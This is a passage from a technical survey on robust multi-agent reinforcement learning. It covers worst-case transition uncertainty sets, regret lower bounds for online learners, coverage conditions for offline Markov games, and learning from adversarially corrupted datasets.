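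Mirror descent is the general form of the penalised policy update, and exponential weights is the case where the penalty is relative entropy. In *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a double-loop version reaches a globally optimal policy even when the inner loop is solved only approximately, within an error tolerance that changes from one iteration to the next. The proof covers policies whose parameters are the action probabilities, and softmax policies, which exponentiate and normalise arbitrary scores to produce probabilities. For the inner loop, they study a similar mirror update of the transition law.

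Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, also penalise each new policy for its relative entropy from the previous one. They fully solve the penalised worst-case problem in every round and prove that the true worst-case value never falls from one round to the next. If the first policy gives every action positive probability, the sequence converges to an optimal robust policy. The theorem gives no convergence rate or bound on the number of samples needed. In their experiments, a small collection of learned transition models replaces the uncertainty set, and each update uses the model with the lowest one-step target.

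None of these arguments carries over directly to games. A single agent can improve steadily because its objective stays the same, but with several agents, each policy change alters the problem the others face. In the two-player example, the exponential-weights policies circle the equilibrium, and they still do with $R = 0.1$ because the contamination only multiplies the payoff differences by 0.9. A guarantee for the last policy therefore requires more than showing that each agent improves against the others' current behaviour. Each agent also has its own worst-case transition law, so the agents cannot all estimate their gradients in a single worst-case environment.

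The $R$-set again partly solves this problem. If all agents share one reward and the same $R$, they also share one reward in the reweighted game, which makes it a Markov potential game. Ding and colleagues prove guarantees for independent policy gradient in such games. If these guarantees held from every state and step, they would give a robust Nash equilibrium through the inequality above. For general-sum games with total-variation or KL sets, there appears to be no proof that simultaneous gradient steps reach even a robust CCE, and no bound on the number of samples they would need.

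## Learning worst-case policies from play

Robust Q-FTRL can query its simulator at any state. Agents that learn by playing observe only transitions drawn from the nominal law $P^0$, but they are evaluated under the worst law in the uncertainty set, which may lead to states that $P^0$ seldom or never reaches. The observations are uncontaminated in this setting, but they may include little or no data from those states.

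Papers on this problem measure progress by regret, which is usually the robust equilibrium gap of each episode's policy, summed over $K$ episodes. If regret grows more slowly than $K$, the average gap goes to zero. Unlike ordinary regret, it does not measure the reward agents lose while learning, because transitions during play do not follow the worst-case law.

*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical learner, which estimates $P^0$ from past transitions and computes worst-case values from the estimate. It then adds a bonus that is large for joint actions it has rarely tried, solves for an equilibrium in each state, and plays the resulting policy for one episode. The bonus steers the agents towards gaps in their data, but it cannot help if no action leads to them.

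### Two games that look the same

*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* describes two games that players cannot tell apart, however long they play. Each game has two players and three steps. The players start in a good state, where each receives a reward of 1. Under $P^0$, they are certain to be in the good state again at step 2, where each receives another 1. A fair coin then decides which of them gets a final reward of 1. Step 2 also has a bad state, which gives no reward. If the players were in it, their joint action would set the odds for the final reward. The paper allows a range of odds, and the table uses one convenient choice.

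| Joint action in the bad state | Player 1's chance of the last reward, game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (1, 2) or (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In game A, player 1 does best with action 1 and player 2 with action 2, whatever the other player does. In game B, the best actions are swapped. In the bad state, an agent that plays its wrong action with probability p could gain 0.4p by always playing the right one.

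Under $P^0$ no agent enters the bad state, so both games produce the same data and the learner's policy in that state cannot depend on which game it is playing. Any probability an agent gives to action 1 is a mistake in one of the games, and the agent's possible gains in the two games add up to 0.4. With two agents, the gains total 0.8 across the four agent-game pairs, so at least one pair has a gain of 0.2 or more, even if the agents mix evenly.

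The uncertainty set makes the mistake count. With a total-variation ball of radius $\sigma$, the adversary can move a share $\sigma$ of the probability at step 1 to the bad state, and both players' worst cases include that move. The robust gap is therefore at least $0.2\sigma$ in one of the games. For $\sigma = 0.1$ that is 0.02 per episode, and a million episodes bring the regret to 20,000 without bringing the average down at all. Joining $H$ copies of the game end to end gives the paper's lower bound, an expected regret of order

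$$\sigma H K$$

for any algorithm.

Farhat and colleagues prove a similar lower bound of order $\sigma K \min\{H, \prod_i A_i\}$. They read it as evidence that large joint action spaces make online learning harder, but regret in the games above is already of order $\sigma HK$ with four joint actions, so the product only caps the bound. Their other lower bound supports the point better. They construct a game in which regret is at least of order $\sqrt{K\prod_i A_i}$ even when the worst case stays among states that $P^0$ can reach.

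### Rare states

A state that $P^0$ reaches occasionally is learnable in principle. The important quantity is how much more often the worst-case law reaches it than $P^0$ does. If the nominal chance of reaching the bad state is one in a million, the adversary can raise it as follows for uncertainty sets of size 0.1.

| Uncertainty set | Worst-case chance of the bad state | Increase |
|---|---|---|
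| Total variation, or the $R$-set | 0.1 | 100,000 times |
| KL divergence | 0.012 | 12,000 times |
| $\chi^2$ divergence | 0.0003 | about 320 times |

The agents need about a million episodes to see the bad state once, and until then their regret grows at the worst-case rate. For a lower bound, let the nominal chance of reaching that state in an episode be $1/K$. The agents then have about a 37% chance of never seeing it in $K$ episodes. Expected regret is at least of order $\sigma K$ for total variation, $\kappa K/\ln K$ for a KL ball of radius $\kappa$, and $\sqrt{\sigma K}$ for a $\chi^2$ ball of radius $\sigma$.

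Therefore, for total variation and KL, no regret bound of order $\sqrt K$ can have constants that ignore how rare the states are, even if impossible states are excluded. The KL bound of Farhat and colleagues, as a later paper by three of the same authors reports it, includes the smallest positive nominal probability $p_{\min}$. The number of episodes it requires contains the factor $e^{2H^2}/p_{\min}$, and $e^{2H^2}$ alone is about $10^{87}$ for $H = 10$ steps.

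### A worst state with nothing left to learn

*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* avoids its own lower bound by assuming that, at every step and under every policy, the lowest robust value among all states is zero. A fail state that gives no reward and cannot be left is enough to ensure this. The paper's examples are soldiers who may be killed, patients who may die and computer games that a player can lose in any round.

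With a fail state, the adversary moves a share $\sigma$ of the probability from the best next states to the fail state, where it contributes nothing. The remaining probability is $1-\sigma$ times a distribution in which no state is more than $1/(1-\sigma)$ times as likely as under $P^0$. (The paper prints $\sigma$ instead of $1-\sigma$ here.) These two factors cancel at every step, so no state other than the fail state has more weight in the robust value than in nominal play, and the agents' own experience covers everything that affects their score.

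The assumption excludes games in which the agents can still do well or badly after the worst has happened. The paper notes that adding a fail state to a game that lacks one does not change its nominal values. However, it does change the robust problem. In the pair of games above, the adversary would choose the fail state over the bad one, so the gap would vanish even though the agents had learned nothing about the bad state.

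The algorithm also needs linear structure, meaning that every transition law is a mixture of $d$ unknown distributions with known weights. The adversary may perturb each of these distributions within a total-variation ball. Regret, here the largest total gain that any one agent could have made, is then of order $dH\min\{H, 1/\sigma\}\sqrt K$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest of the agents' radii. For this rate to hold, any linearly independent feature vectors must be independent by a fixed margin, and every nominal next-state law must have a density. The paper shows that its analysis needs some condition of this kind, using an example with three states, two actions and two steps in which the bonuses add up to order $K$. Taken literally, the density condition excludes laws on finitely many states. It also excludes a fail state that leads to itself with certainty, which is the device that was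 meant to secure the zero minimum.

### Staying within reach of the data

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) drops both the fail-state and linearity assumptions. It allows total-variation, KL and $\chi^2$ balls, but only includes transition laws that give no probability to next states that are impossible under $P^0$. This restriction excludes the original pair of games and any fault whose consequences never occur in training.

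Their learner evaluates each candidate joint policy by fitting a second function, which turns the worst-case average into an ordinary average under $P^0$. It subtracts a penalty if the fitted values are inconsistent with past data, treats the results as the payoffs of one large game between whole policies, and plays an equilibrium of that game. Regret is the sum of the episodes' robust gaps, and the bound is of order

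$$D\sqrt K + HD + H B^2 \sqrt{K \ln N},$$

plus an error for imperfect fitting. $N$ grows with the number of candidate functions and policies, $B$ bounds the loss used in the fit, and $D$ measures how far small errors on past data can coexist with large errors in worst-case values.

The proof requires a finite class of candidate value functions that contains every member's robust Bellman update under every joint policy. This excludes many convenient classes, and enlarging a class can break the condition as easily as repair it. For total variation, the number of episodes needed also depends on a coefficient that measures the mismatch between worst-case and nominal visits.

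For KL, Ghosh and colleagues' figure for finite games has no such coefficient, so it cannot hold for arbitrarily rare states unless $D$ or $B$ depends on how rare they are. The dependence is more likely in $B$, because the fitted loss grows with the ratio of worst-case to nominal probability, which is 12,000 in the example. The bound limits the data needed, not the computation. With two agents, two actions each, ten states and ten steps, the algorithm would have to evaluate about $10^{60}$ joint policies in every episode.

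### Visiting what a deviation would reach

*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* makes the coverage requirement explicit. At each step, play under the worst-case law may reach no combination of state and joint action more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the pooled past data. In the one-in-a-million example with total variation, $C$ would be about 100,000. Random exploration limits only the part of this ratio that comes from actions. If the players choose uniformly among four joint actions 10% of the time, that part is at most 40. The states contribute their own factor, which no choice of actions can reduce if $P^0$ does not lead to those states.

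The players can visit states that a deviation would reach. With a small probability $p$, the algorithm has one player switch to its best response for an episode. Given coverage, a value class closed under the robust update, and accurate estimates of the worst case, regret over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt K$ when the uncertainty sets are total-variation, KL or $\chi^2$ balls. In the linear case, if coverage comes only from the best-response episodes, the regret has terms of order $\sqrt{K/p}$, $1/p^2$ and $pK$. Setting $p = K^{-1/3}$ makes all three of order $K^{2/3}$.

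Regret has a weaker meaning in this paper. It adds up how far player 1's worst-case value falls short of the game's robust value, and episodes where player 1 does better count as negative. In the two-player example from the first section, suppose the row player always chooses top and the column player always chooses left. This gives a value of 0.9, compared with a game value of 0.48, so with no uncertainty the regret falls by 0.42 per episode, even though the column player could gain 0.6 by switching to right. The paper warns that low regret does not certify an approximate Nash equilibrium. Its model also has nature choose the environment that is worst for player 1, so only player 1 is protected from a bad environment.

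### Practising in the worst environment

Gai and Shi instead let agents request episodes in a perturbed environment, much as engineers train robots and self-driving cars under deliberately hard conditions. The agents submit a joint policy and a guess at the value function, and receive a trajectory drawn from the transition law in the uncertainty set that is worst for that guess. To learn about step $h$, they play the first $h-1$ steps in this environment, using low value estimates, and then take one transition from $P^0$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about one practice episode in ten would enter the bad state of the hard instance, and a few dozen episodes would be enough to tell which game it was.

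This approach needs neither a fail state nor a limit on where the adversary can lead the agents. It does require a way to produce the perturbed environment, so learners with access only to the real environment cannot use it. The uncertainty set is again a total-variation ball defined after averaging over the other agents' policies, with linear features for each agent.

The regret is of order $H^2 d \max_i A_i \sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, but it counts only the policy learned in each round. With $n$ agents, each round uses about $nHT^2$ trajectories. For two agents with two actions each, $H = d = 10$ and a target gap of 1, the bound gives four million rounds and about $10^{21}$ trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the gap takes 64 times as many trajectories, whereas with regret of order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes it would take four times as many episodes.

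| Result | Uncertainty set | Main condition | What regret adds up | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* | Total variation around $d$ component laws | Lowest value zero, well-spread features | Each agent's gap, then the largest total | $dH\min\{H,1/\sigma\}\sqrt K$ |
| Gai and Shi | Total variation after averaging | Access to perturbed environments | Each agent's gap per round, then the largest total | $H^2 d\max_i A_i\sqrt T$ |
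| Ghosh and colleagues | Total variation, KL or $\chi^2$, no new states | Class closed under robust updates | Largest gap in each episode | $(D + HB^2\sqrt{\ln N})\sqrt K$ |
| *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* | Total variation, KL or $\chi^2$ | Bounded visit ratio $C$ | Player 1's shortfall from the game value | $\sqrt K$, or $K^{2/3}$ |

### Does the contamination set escape?

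None of these four results covers the $R$-set. Its term $R\min_{s'} V(s')$ does not affect which actions the agents prefer, so one might expect unvisited states to stop mattering.

They still matter, because the minimum depends on the agents' own policies. An agent that plays better in the worst state raises its value there, and therefore its robust value from the start. In the pair of games, a gain of 0.2 in the bad state becomes $0.2(1-R)$ under the $R$-set, and the adversary sends play there with probability $R$. For $R = 0.1$ the gap is at least 0.018 per episode, compared with 0.02 for total variation. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so regret is at least of order $R(1-R)HK$.

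Total variation is no different in this respect. Its worst-case average can be written as

$$\sigma \min_{s'} V(s') + \max_{\alpha}\big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P^0}[\min(V,\alpha)] - \sigma\alpha \big\},$$

where the second part involves only next states that $P^0$ can produce. Unvisited states enter through the minimum alone, just as in the $R$-set.

The $R$-set does make the damage easy to bound. Let the agents learn an $\eta$-approximate equilibrium of the reweighted game by ordinary play under $P^0$, with the rewards of step $h$ multiplied by $(1-R)^{h-1}$. Their robust value is at least their reweighted value, since rewards are never negative. A deviation can be worth at most $RH(H-1)/2$ more in the robust game than in the reweighted one, so

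$$\mathrm{Gap}^R(\pi) \le \eta + \frac{RH(H-1)}{2}.$$

The last term bounds the reward lost by not knowing the unvisited states, and it equals the earlier bound on the reward lost to robustness. Over ten steps, it is small for $R = 0.01$, but for $R = 0.1$ it is almost half the possible reward, so the bound guarantees little.

If the game has a fail state, the last term disappears. Every policy's robust value then equals its reweighted value, and any ordinary online algorithm is enough. Jin and colleagues' V-learning, for example, would find a robust CCE within the number of episodes its guarantee gives for an ordinary CCE, with no condition on features or coverage.

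If the environment has no fail state, the agents need practice in the worst state at each step and in the states that follow it. The agents cannot identify the worst state from nominal play, because a state they have never visited may be worse than any they have visited. Someone who knows the environment has to name the likely candidates and start some training episodes in those states.

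## Limits on any guarantee from corrupted data

When an adversary has altered a dataset, the learner may be unable to tell which of two games produced it, no matter how many records it contains. The learner must then choose one policy for both games. Agents that learn by playing, by contrast, see only genuine transitions, though perhaps too few from rare states.

In the replacement attack on the two-player example, the good state follows (bottom, right) in the data with frequency 0.2. Its true probability is 0.2 if the data are clean and 0.6 if an adversary with ε = 10% has corrupted them. A learner that trusts the data has a gap of 0.3 in the game where the true probability is 0.6. A learner can hedge by having the row player pick top with probability 0.65 and the column player pick left with probability 0.19, which gives a gap of about 0.07 in either game. No pair of policies does better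 in both games, so no algorithm can guarantee a gap below about 0.07 in this example.

### A lower bound that grows with H, d and ε

Nika and colleagues turn this ambiguity into a theorem about two-player zero-sum linear Markov games. For every learning algorithm there exist a game, a data-collecting distribution, a corruption level ε and an attack such that, with probability at least 1/4, the learned policies have an equilibrium gap of at least

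$$c\,H d\,\varepsilon,$$

where $c > 0$ is a universal constant and the gap adds the two players' possible gains. The usual notation is Ω(Hdε). The number of records does not appear in the bound, so collecting more data does not help while the adversary's share stays the same.

The proof uses a finite game with one feature for each combination of state and joint action, so $d = S A_1 A_2$. The states form a tree, and each joint action moves the players down one level until they reach a leaf, where they stay for the rest of the episode. The tree is shallow enough that they spend about half the episode or more at the leaf.

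In one of the bottom states, the row player has an obvious best action and the column player chooses between two columns. With the second column, the column player loses $2\alpha$ per step on average. With the first, it loses $\alpha$ in one version of the game and $3\alpha$ in the other. If it picks the first column with probability $q$, its avoidable loss per step is $\alpha(1-q)$ in the first version and $\alpha q$ in the second. These sum to $\alpha$ per step, so over $H/2$ steps the gap is at least $\alpha H/4$ in one of the two versions.

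The adversary now has to make the two versions look alike. They differ only in the first column, which in the second version produces an extra reward of 1 with probability $2\alpha$. The proof chooses the data-collecting distribution so that this difference falls on the rarest of the $d$ combinations of state and joint action, which holds at most $1/d$ of the records. With $\alpha = d\varepsilon/2$, the extra rewards would appear in at most a share $2\alpha/d = \varepsilon$ of all records on average, which is the adversary's budget. The adversary adds these rewards to data from the first version, and the learner cannot tell the result from data from the second.

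The probability of 1/4 comes from randomness in the sampling. With probability at least 1/2, the rarest combination has no more records than expected. Given that, with probability at least 1/2, the adversary can make all the changes it needs within its limit.

For instance, ten states with two actions per player give $d = 40$, and with ε = 1%, $\alpha$ is 0.2. The players take two steps to reach the bottom of the tree, which leaves eight in a ten-step episode. The gaps in the two versions then add up to at least 1.6, so one of them is at least 0.8. The construction requires $d\varepsilon < 2/3$. Once $d\varepsilon$ reaches 1, the adversary can control every record of the rarest combination, so a larger budget gives it no further advantage there.

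This attack falsifies only rewards, but a similar one falsifies transitions. Suppose the players act only at the first step, then reach either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 in each of the remaining $H-1$ steps, or a bad state, which gives none. An error of $\delta$ in the probability of the good state then changes the value by $\delta(H-1)$. The adversary must rewrite the rest of each episode it corrupts so that the false next state matches the start of the following record. Its budget of $\varepsilon HK$ records covers $\varepsilon K$ complete episodes. It can concentrate these on the rarest joint action, so the gap is again of order $Hd\varepsilon$.

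The argument comes from *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which proved a bound of the same order for a single agent. That bound holds for every data-collecting distribution, even one the learner designed before it knew the environment. It also holds when the adversary knows only the distribution and never sees the dataset. Both results also apply to games, because a single-agent problem is a game in which the second player has only one action.

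Robust methods for estimating a mean or fitting one regression can have errors that do not grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues explain that the factor $d$ arises here because the learner faces many estimation tasks with one mixed dataset. The adversary can target a single task and raise its contamination from ε to about $d\varepsilon$. If $d \ge 1/\varepsilon$, no useful worst-case guarantee remains. A finite game with 100 states and ten actions per player has $d = 10{,}000$, so corrupting 0.01% of the records is enough to rule out such a guarantee.

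The rarest combination holds at most a share $1/d$ of the records, and only when the data are perfectly even. If the combination that matters holds a smaller share $w$, the same argument gives a gap of order $H\varepsilon/w$, up to the point where the adversary controls all of that combination's records. Any upper bound for an adversary that chooses which records to replace must grow at least this fast. Single-agent results with a total corruption budget have the same form. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) gives a lower bound of order $d\zeta/n$ for a budget $\zeta$ and a dataset of size $n$. In *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024), the bound is of order $C/(T \cdot \mathrm{Cov})$ for a budget $C$ and $T$ episodes, where $\mathrm{Cov}$ measures how well the data cover the possible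 models.

### Four kinds of coverage

The share $w$ matters only for states and joint actions that affect the equilibrium gap. Coverage conditions specify these. For Nika and colleagues, a dataset covers a policy pair if, at every step, the recorded players had a positive probability of producing each combination of state and joint action that the pair can produce at that step.

Uniform coverage requires this of every combination at every step. For linear games there is a version with a number attached,

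$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[\phi_h \phi_h^{\top}\big] \succeq \kappa I, \qquad \kappa > 0,$$

where $\phi_h$ is the feature vector at step $h$, the average is over the data-collecting policy $\rho$, and $\succeq$ means that the difference has no negative eigenvalue. In a finite game $\kappa$ is simply the share of the rarest combination. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so $\kappa$ cannot exceed $1/d$.

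Unilateral coverage is a weaker condition. Let $(\pi^\star, \nu^\star)$ be a Nash equilibrium. The data must cover $(\pi^\star, \nu)$ for every policy $\nu$ of the column player and $(\pi, \nu^\star)$ for every policy $\pi$ of the row player, but need not cover joint actions that arise only when both players deviate from the equilibrium.

Low relative uncertainty is the counterpart for linear games. Let $\Lambda_h$ be the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi_h\phi_h^{\top}$ over the $K$ recorded episodes. The condition is that some constant $c_1 > 0$ satisfies

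$$\Lambda_h \succeq I + c_1 K\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\big[\phi_h\phi_h^{\top}\big]$$

for every pair $(\pi,\nu)$ in which at least one player follows its equilibrium policy. In the two-player example with a quarter of the data in each cell, the tightest requirement comes from (bottom, right). A row player that always chooses bottom, against the column player's equilibrium mix, produces this cell 70% of the time. Hence $c_1$ can be at most $0.25/0.7$, or about 0.36.

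*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022) introduces the term "relative uncertainty" for the largest expected sum of $\sqrt{\phi_h^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_h}$ along an episode when one player may deviate from an equilibrium. If the game has several equilibria, the definition uses the smallest of their values. In a finite game, each term is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ for a combination of state and actions with $n$ records, or about 0.06 for 250 records. The paper bounds its algorithm's gap on clean data by a multiple of this sum, so a small value is enough for learning.

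The weakest condition requires the data to cover only the equilibrium pair. The number of joint actions that must be covered can differ greatly between conditions. The table assumes a one-step game with ten actions per player and an equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

| Condition | What the data must cover | Joint actions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Everything | 100 |
| Unilateral, or low relative uncertainty | The equilibrium and every one-sided departure from it | 19 |
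| Equilibrium only | The equilibrium pair | 1 |

In the two-player example the three rows coincide, because both players randomise over all their actions in equilibrium and so reach every cell.

Nika and colleagues prove that, if the features have full rank, the eigenvalue condition implies uniform coverage, which implies unilateral coverage, which implies low relative uncertainty with high probability, which implies coverage of the equilibrium. In finite games, the eigenvalue condition is equivalent to uniform coverage, and low relative uncertainty is equivalent to unilateral coverage. In linear games, low relative uncertainty can be weaker than unilateral coverage, because records of some joint actions may give information about others. For example, if each player's action adds a fixed amount to the payoff in a two-by-two game, the payoffs in three cells determine the fourth.

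### Why covering the equilibrium is not enough

A single agent needs data only on the policy it wants to match. Zhang and colleagues show that, with enough clean data, a pessimistic learner does at least about as well as any policy the data cover. For two players, Cui and Du (2022) prove in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that covering an equilibrium is not enough and that unilateral coverage is necessary.

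Two small games show why. Suppose the players in the data chose only (row 1, column 1) and (row 2, column 2), and the row player received 0.5 each time. The other two cells never appear. The tables show the row player's payoffs.

| Game 1 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

| Game 2 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

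In game 1 the row player always prefers row 1 and the column player always prefers column 1, so (row 1, column 1) is the equilibrium. In game 2 the equilibrium is (row 2, column 2). The dataset covers both equilibria and looks the same in either game.

Let the learned policies choose row 1 with probability $x$ and column 1 with probability $y$. In game 1, the row player's best reply earns $1 - y/2$, and the column player's best reply holds the row player to $x/2$. In game 2 these values are $(1+y)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two players' possible gains therefore gives

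$$\mathrm{Gap}_1 = 1 - \frac{x+y}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_2 = \frac{x+y}{2}.$$

The gaps sum to 1 for any choice of $x$ and $y$, so one of them is at least 1/2. If the gap counts only the larger of the two players' gains, the same calculation gives at least 1/4. The learner cannot avoid this lower bound by randomising or by collecting more data on the two recorded cells.

The example above requires the recorded players to coordinate, since two players who randomise independently would sometimes land in the other cells. A variant removes this requirement. Let the recorded column player always choose column 1, where the payoff is 0.5 in both rows. In column 2, the payoff is 0.5 in row 1 and 0 in row 2 in the first game, and the other way round in the second. Then (row 1, column 1) is an equilibrium of the first game and (row 2, column 1) of the second, and the data cover both. With $x$ again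 the probability of row 1, the gaps are $(1-x)/2$ and $x/2$, so one of them is at least 1/4. The learner cannot tell which row is right because the data never include the column player deviating to column 2.

### Coverage before and after the attack

This problem can arise without an adversary, but an adversary that may rewrite whole records can also cause it. Suppose that 1,000 records from the first pair of games include 50 for each off-diagonal cell, and ε = 10%. The adversary can relabel all 100 off-diagonal records as diagonal records with a reward of 0.5. The learner then receives exactly the dataset of the counterexample, even though the clean data covered every cell, so the learner's gap is at least 1/2 in one of the games.

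A coverage condition on the corrupted data restricts both the recorded players and the adversary, because it rules out attacks that erase the relevant records. A coverage condition on the clean data restricts only the players and still allows those attacks. It is the weaker assumption in this sense, and a guarantee based on it is harder to prove. If the covariates are clean, the two conditions are the same.

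Replacing a share ε of the records lowers the share of any cell, and the smallest eigenvalue in the uniform condition, by at most ε. If every relevant cell holds at least 30% of the clean data and ε is 1%, each still holds at least 29% after the corruption. The distinction between the two conditions matters most when a relevant share is close to ε or below it.

A practical advantage of measuring uniform coverage after the attack is that the learner can check it by counting the records it was given, although the attacker may have invented some of them. Counting is not enough to check unilateral coverage, even with uncorrupted records, because the learner would first have to know the equilibrium.

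### When the learner does not know ε

Pessimistic methods need the contamination level ε as an input, because Zhang and colleagues prove that these methods cannot, in general, infer it from the data. If an algorithm's error on clean data goes to zero as the dataset grows, then for every ε up to 1/2 there is a problem in which an adversary contaminating the data at that level makes the algorithm lose at least 1/2, with probability at least 1/4.

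Their construction has one agent, one step and two actions. Suppose that ε = 5% and that 50 of 1,000 records are for action 1, all of them successes, while action 2 succeeded in half of its 950 records. This dataset has two explanations:

- The data are clean, and action 1 always succeeds.
- Action 1 always fails, and the adversary has turned all 50 of its failures into successes.

An algorithm whose error vanishes on clean data has to choose action 1, because the first explanation may be true. If the second is true instead, the algorithm gets 0, while action 2 would have given it 0.5. In the general version, action 1 appears in a share $p \ge \varepsilon$ of the records, and its success rate is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2p}$ under the first explanation and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2p}$ under the second. The loss is then $\varepsilon/(2p)$, which is largest at $p = \varepsilon$.

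Nika and colleagues extend the result to zero-sum linear Markov games by giving the second player a single action. Under low relative uncertainty, any algorithm whose gap vanishes on clean data has a gap of at least 1/2 in one of two games, again with probability at least 1/4.

Both papers contrast this with uniform coverage, where their algorithms need no pessimism and have a worst-case corruption error of order $H^2\varepsilon/\kappa$ or $H^3\varepsilon/\kappa$. These algorithms can run without knowing ε, provided that the robust regression routine inside them can too. But the data in the construction also satisfy uniform coverage, with $\kappa = \varepsilon$, because they include both actions. The results are still consistent, since $\varepsilon/\kappa$ is then 1 and the upper bound is vacuous. Not knowing ε is therefore harmless only when every relevant share is well above ε.

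Knowing ε also helps less in a game than for a single agent. A single agent that knows that up to 5% of its records may be false can ignore action 1 and still be sure of doing about as well as action 2, which has most of the data. The equilibrium gap, however, depends on every possible deviation, including a switch to action 1. If the learner chooses action 1 with probability $x$, its gap is $(1-x)/2$ under the first explanation and $x/2$ under the second. Both explanations are consistent with an upper limit of 5%, so whatever $x$ is, the gap is at least 1/4 under one of them.

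Maity and Mitra point out that their method for Q-learning with false rewards can use any upper bound on ε, but the error then depends on that bound instead of the true value. A cautious bound therefore reduces accuracy even when the data are clean.

### Rewards without a fixed range

Some recent lower bounds grow with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is much larger than ε when ε is small. At ε = 1% the two are 0.1 and 0.01. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, study the estimation of one fixed policy's value when each reward is false with probability ε. They assume that true rewards have bounded means and a variance of at most $\rho^2$, but no maximum size. With discount factor γ, any estimator then has an error of at least a constant times

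$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{1-\gamma}$$

in some problem, with probability at least 1/2. Their later Q-learning paper has a lower bound of the same form for the best policy's value, with probability at least 1/4. It holds even if the learner observes every state and action at every time step.

The proof compares two problems, each with only one state and one action. In the first, the reward is usually 0, but with probability $\frac{\varepsilon}{4(1-\varepsilon)}$ it is $\rho/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the second, the rare reward is $-\rho/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The adversary adds mostly negative rewards to the first problem and mostly positive ones to the second. Either way, the learner sees each extreme reward with probability $\varepsilon/2$ and 0 the rest of the time. Since the observed rewards have the same distribution in both problems but the true means are $\pm\frac{\rho\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{4(1-\varepsilon)}$,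 no estimator can be close to both means.

The agent has no policy to choose in this problem, so the bound applies to value estimates and not to the equilibrium gap. Adding a second action whose reward is always 0 gives a bound on the gap too, because the agent should take the first action in one problem and avoid it in the other.

The construction depends on rewards of size $\rho/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which grow as ε shrinks. For $\rho = 1$, they are 10 at ε = 1% and 100 at ε = 0.01%. If rewards must stay between −1 and 1, $\rho$ can be at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in this construction, and the bound $\rho\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ falls to ε. More generally, if all outcomes lie in a known range, false records that make up a share $\varepsilon/w$ of a cell can move its average by at most $\varepsilon/w$ times the length of that range. In an episodic game with rewards between 0 and 1, values lie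 between 0 and $H$, so a false next state can do only limited harm. These lower bounds therefore do not show that a $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term is necessary in an upper bound for such games.

The damage also depends on whether rewards and transitions are random. Maity and Mitra note that if rewards are noiseless, the median of the observations for each state and action recovers the true reward exactly when most records are honest. Likewise, if each joint action always leads to the same next state, a majority vote finds that state whenever the cell's clean share is more than $2\varepsilon$. With random transitions, false outcomes can look like ordinary random variation, and the error in a cell can be of order $\varepsilon/w$ even when most of its records are honest.

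## Pessimistic value estimates from corrupted data

Corrupted records can leave a learner unable to tell two games apart, but it can still limit the damage by estimating how wrong each of its estimates may be and choosing policies that do well even if those errors are unfavorable. This is simple in a small finite game. In a linear game, where one fit estimates values for many states, it requires robust regression.

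### Averages in a finite game

In a finite game, the learner can average the outcomes $r + V(s')$ recorded in each cell, where $V$ is its value estimate for the next step. If it cuts off impossible outcomes, so that the rest lie in a range of length $B$, false outcomes can move a cell's average by at most $Bε/p$, where $p$ is the cell's share of the data. This limit also holds when the adversary relabels records, if $p$ is measured in the data the learner receives.

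To see why, let $m$ be the cell's average before the attack. An added record can raise the average only in proportion to the distance from $m$ to the top of the range, and a removed record only in proportion to the distance from $m$ to the bottom. These two distances add up to $B$, and the adversary adds at most a share ε of the step's records and removes at most as many. The same reasoning limits a downward shift. The bound has the same order in ε and the cell's share as the lower bounds, so robust statistics can offer little improvement in a small table with bounded outcomes.

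### Why least squares fails in a linear game

A linear game may have too many states for separate averages. The learner instead looks for a weight vector $w$ such that $\phi^{\top}w$ predicts $r + V(s')$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector of the state and joint action. *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, which assumes clean data, uses regularised least squares:

$$w = \Lambda^{-1}\sum_{\tau=1}^{K} \phi_\tau\,\big(r_\tau + V(s'_\tau)\big), \qquad \Lambda = I + \sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^{\top}.$$

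One record with an unusual feature can swing this fit. For example, suppose there is a single feature and 100 records, each with $\phi = 0.1$ and outcome 0.05, so the true slope is 0.5. An adversary with ε = 1% replaces one record with another that has $\phi = 1$ and outcome 0. Least squares weights records by the square of the feature, so the false record counts as much as 100 genuine ones. Ignoring the identity matrix in $\Lambda$, the slope falls to about 0.25. If the data already contain one genuine record with $\phi = 1$, the adversary only has to falsify its outcome. The error affects every state and joint action that shares the feature, whereas in a finite game it would stay in one cell.

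### Robust least squares

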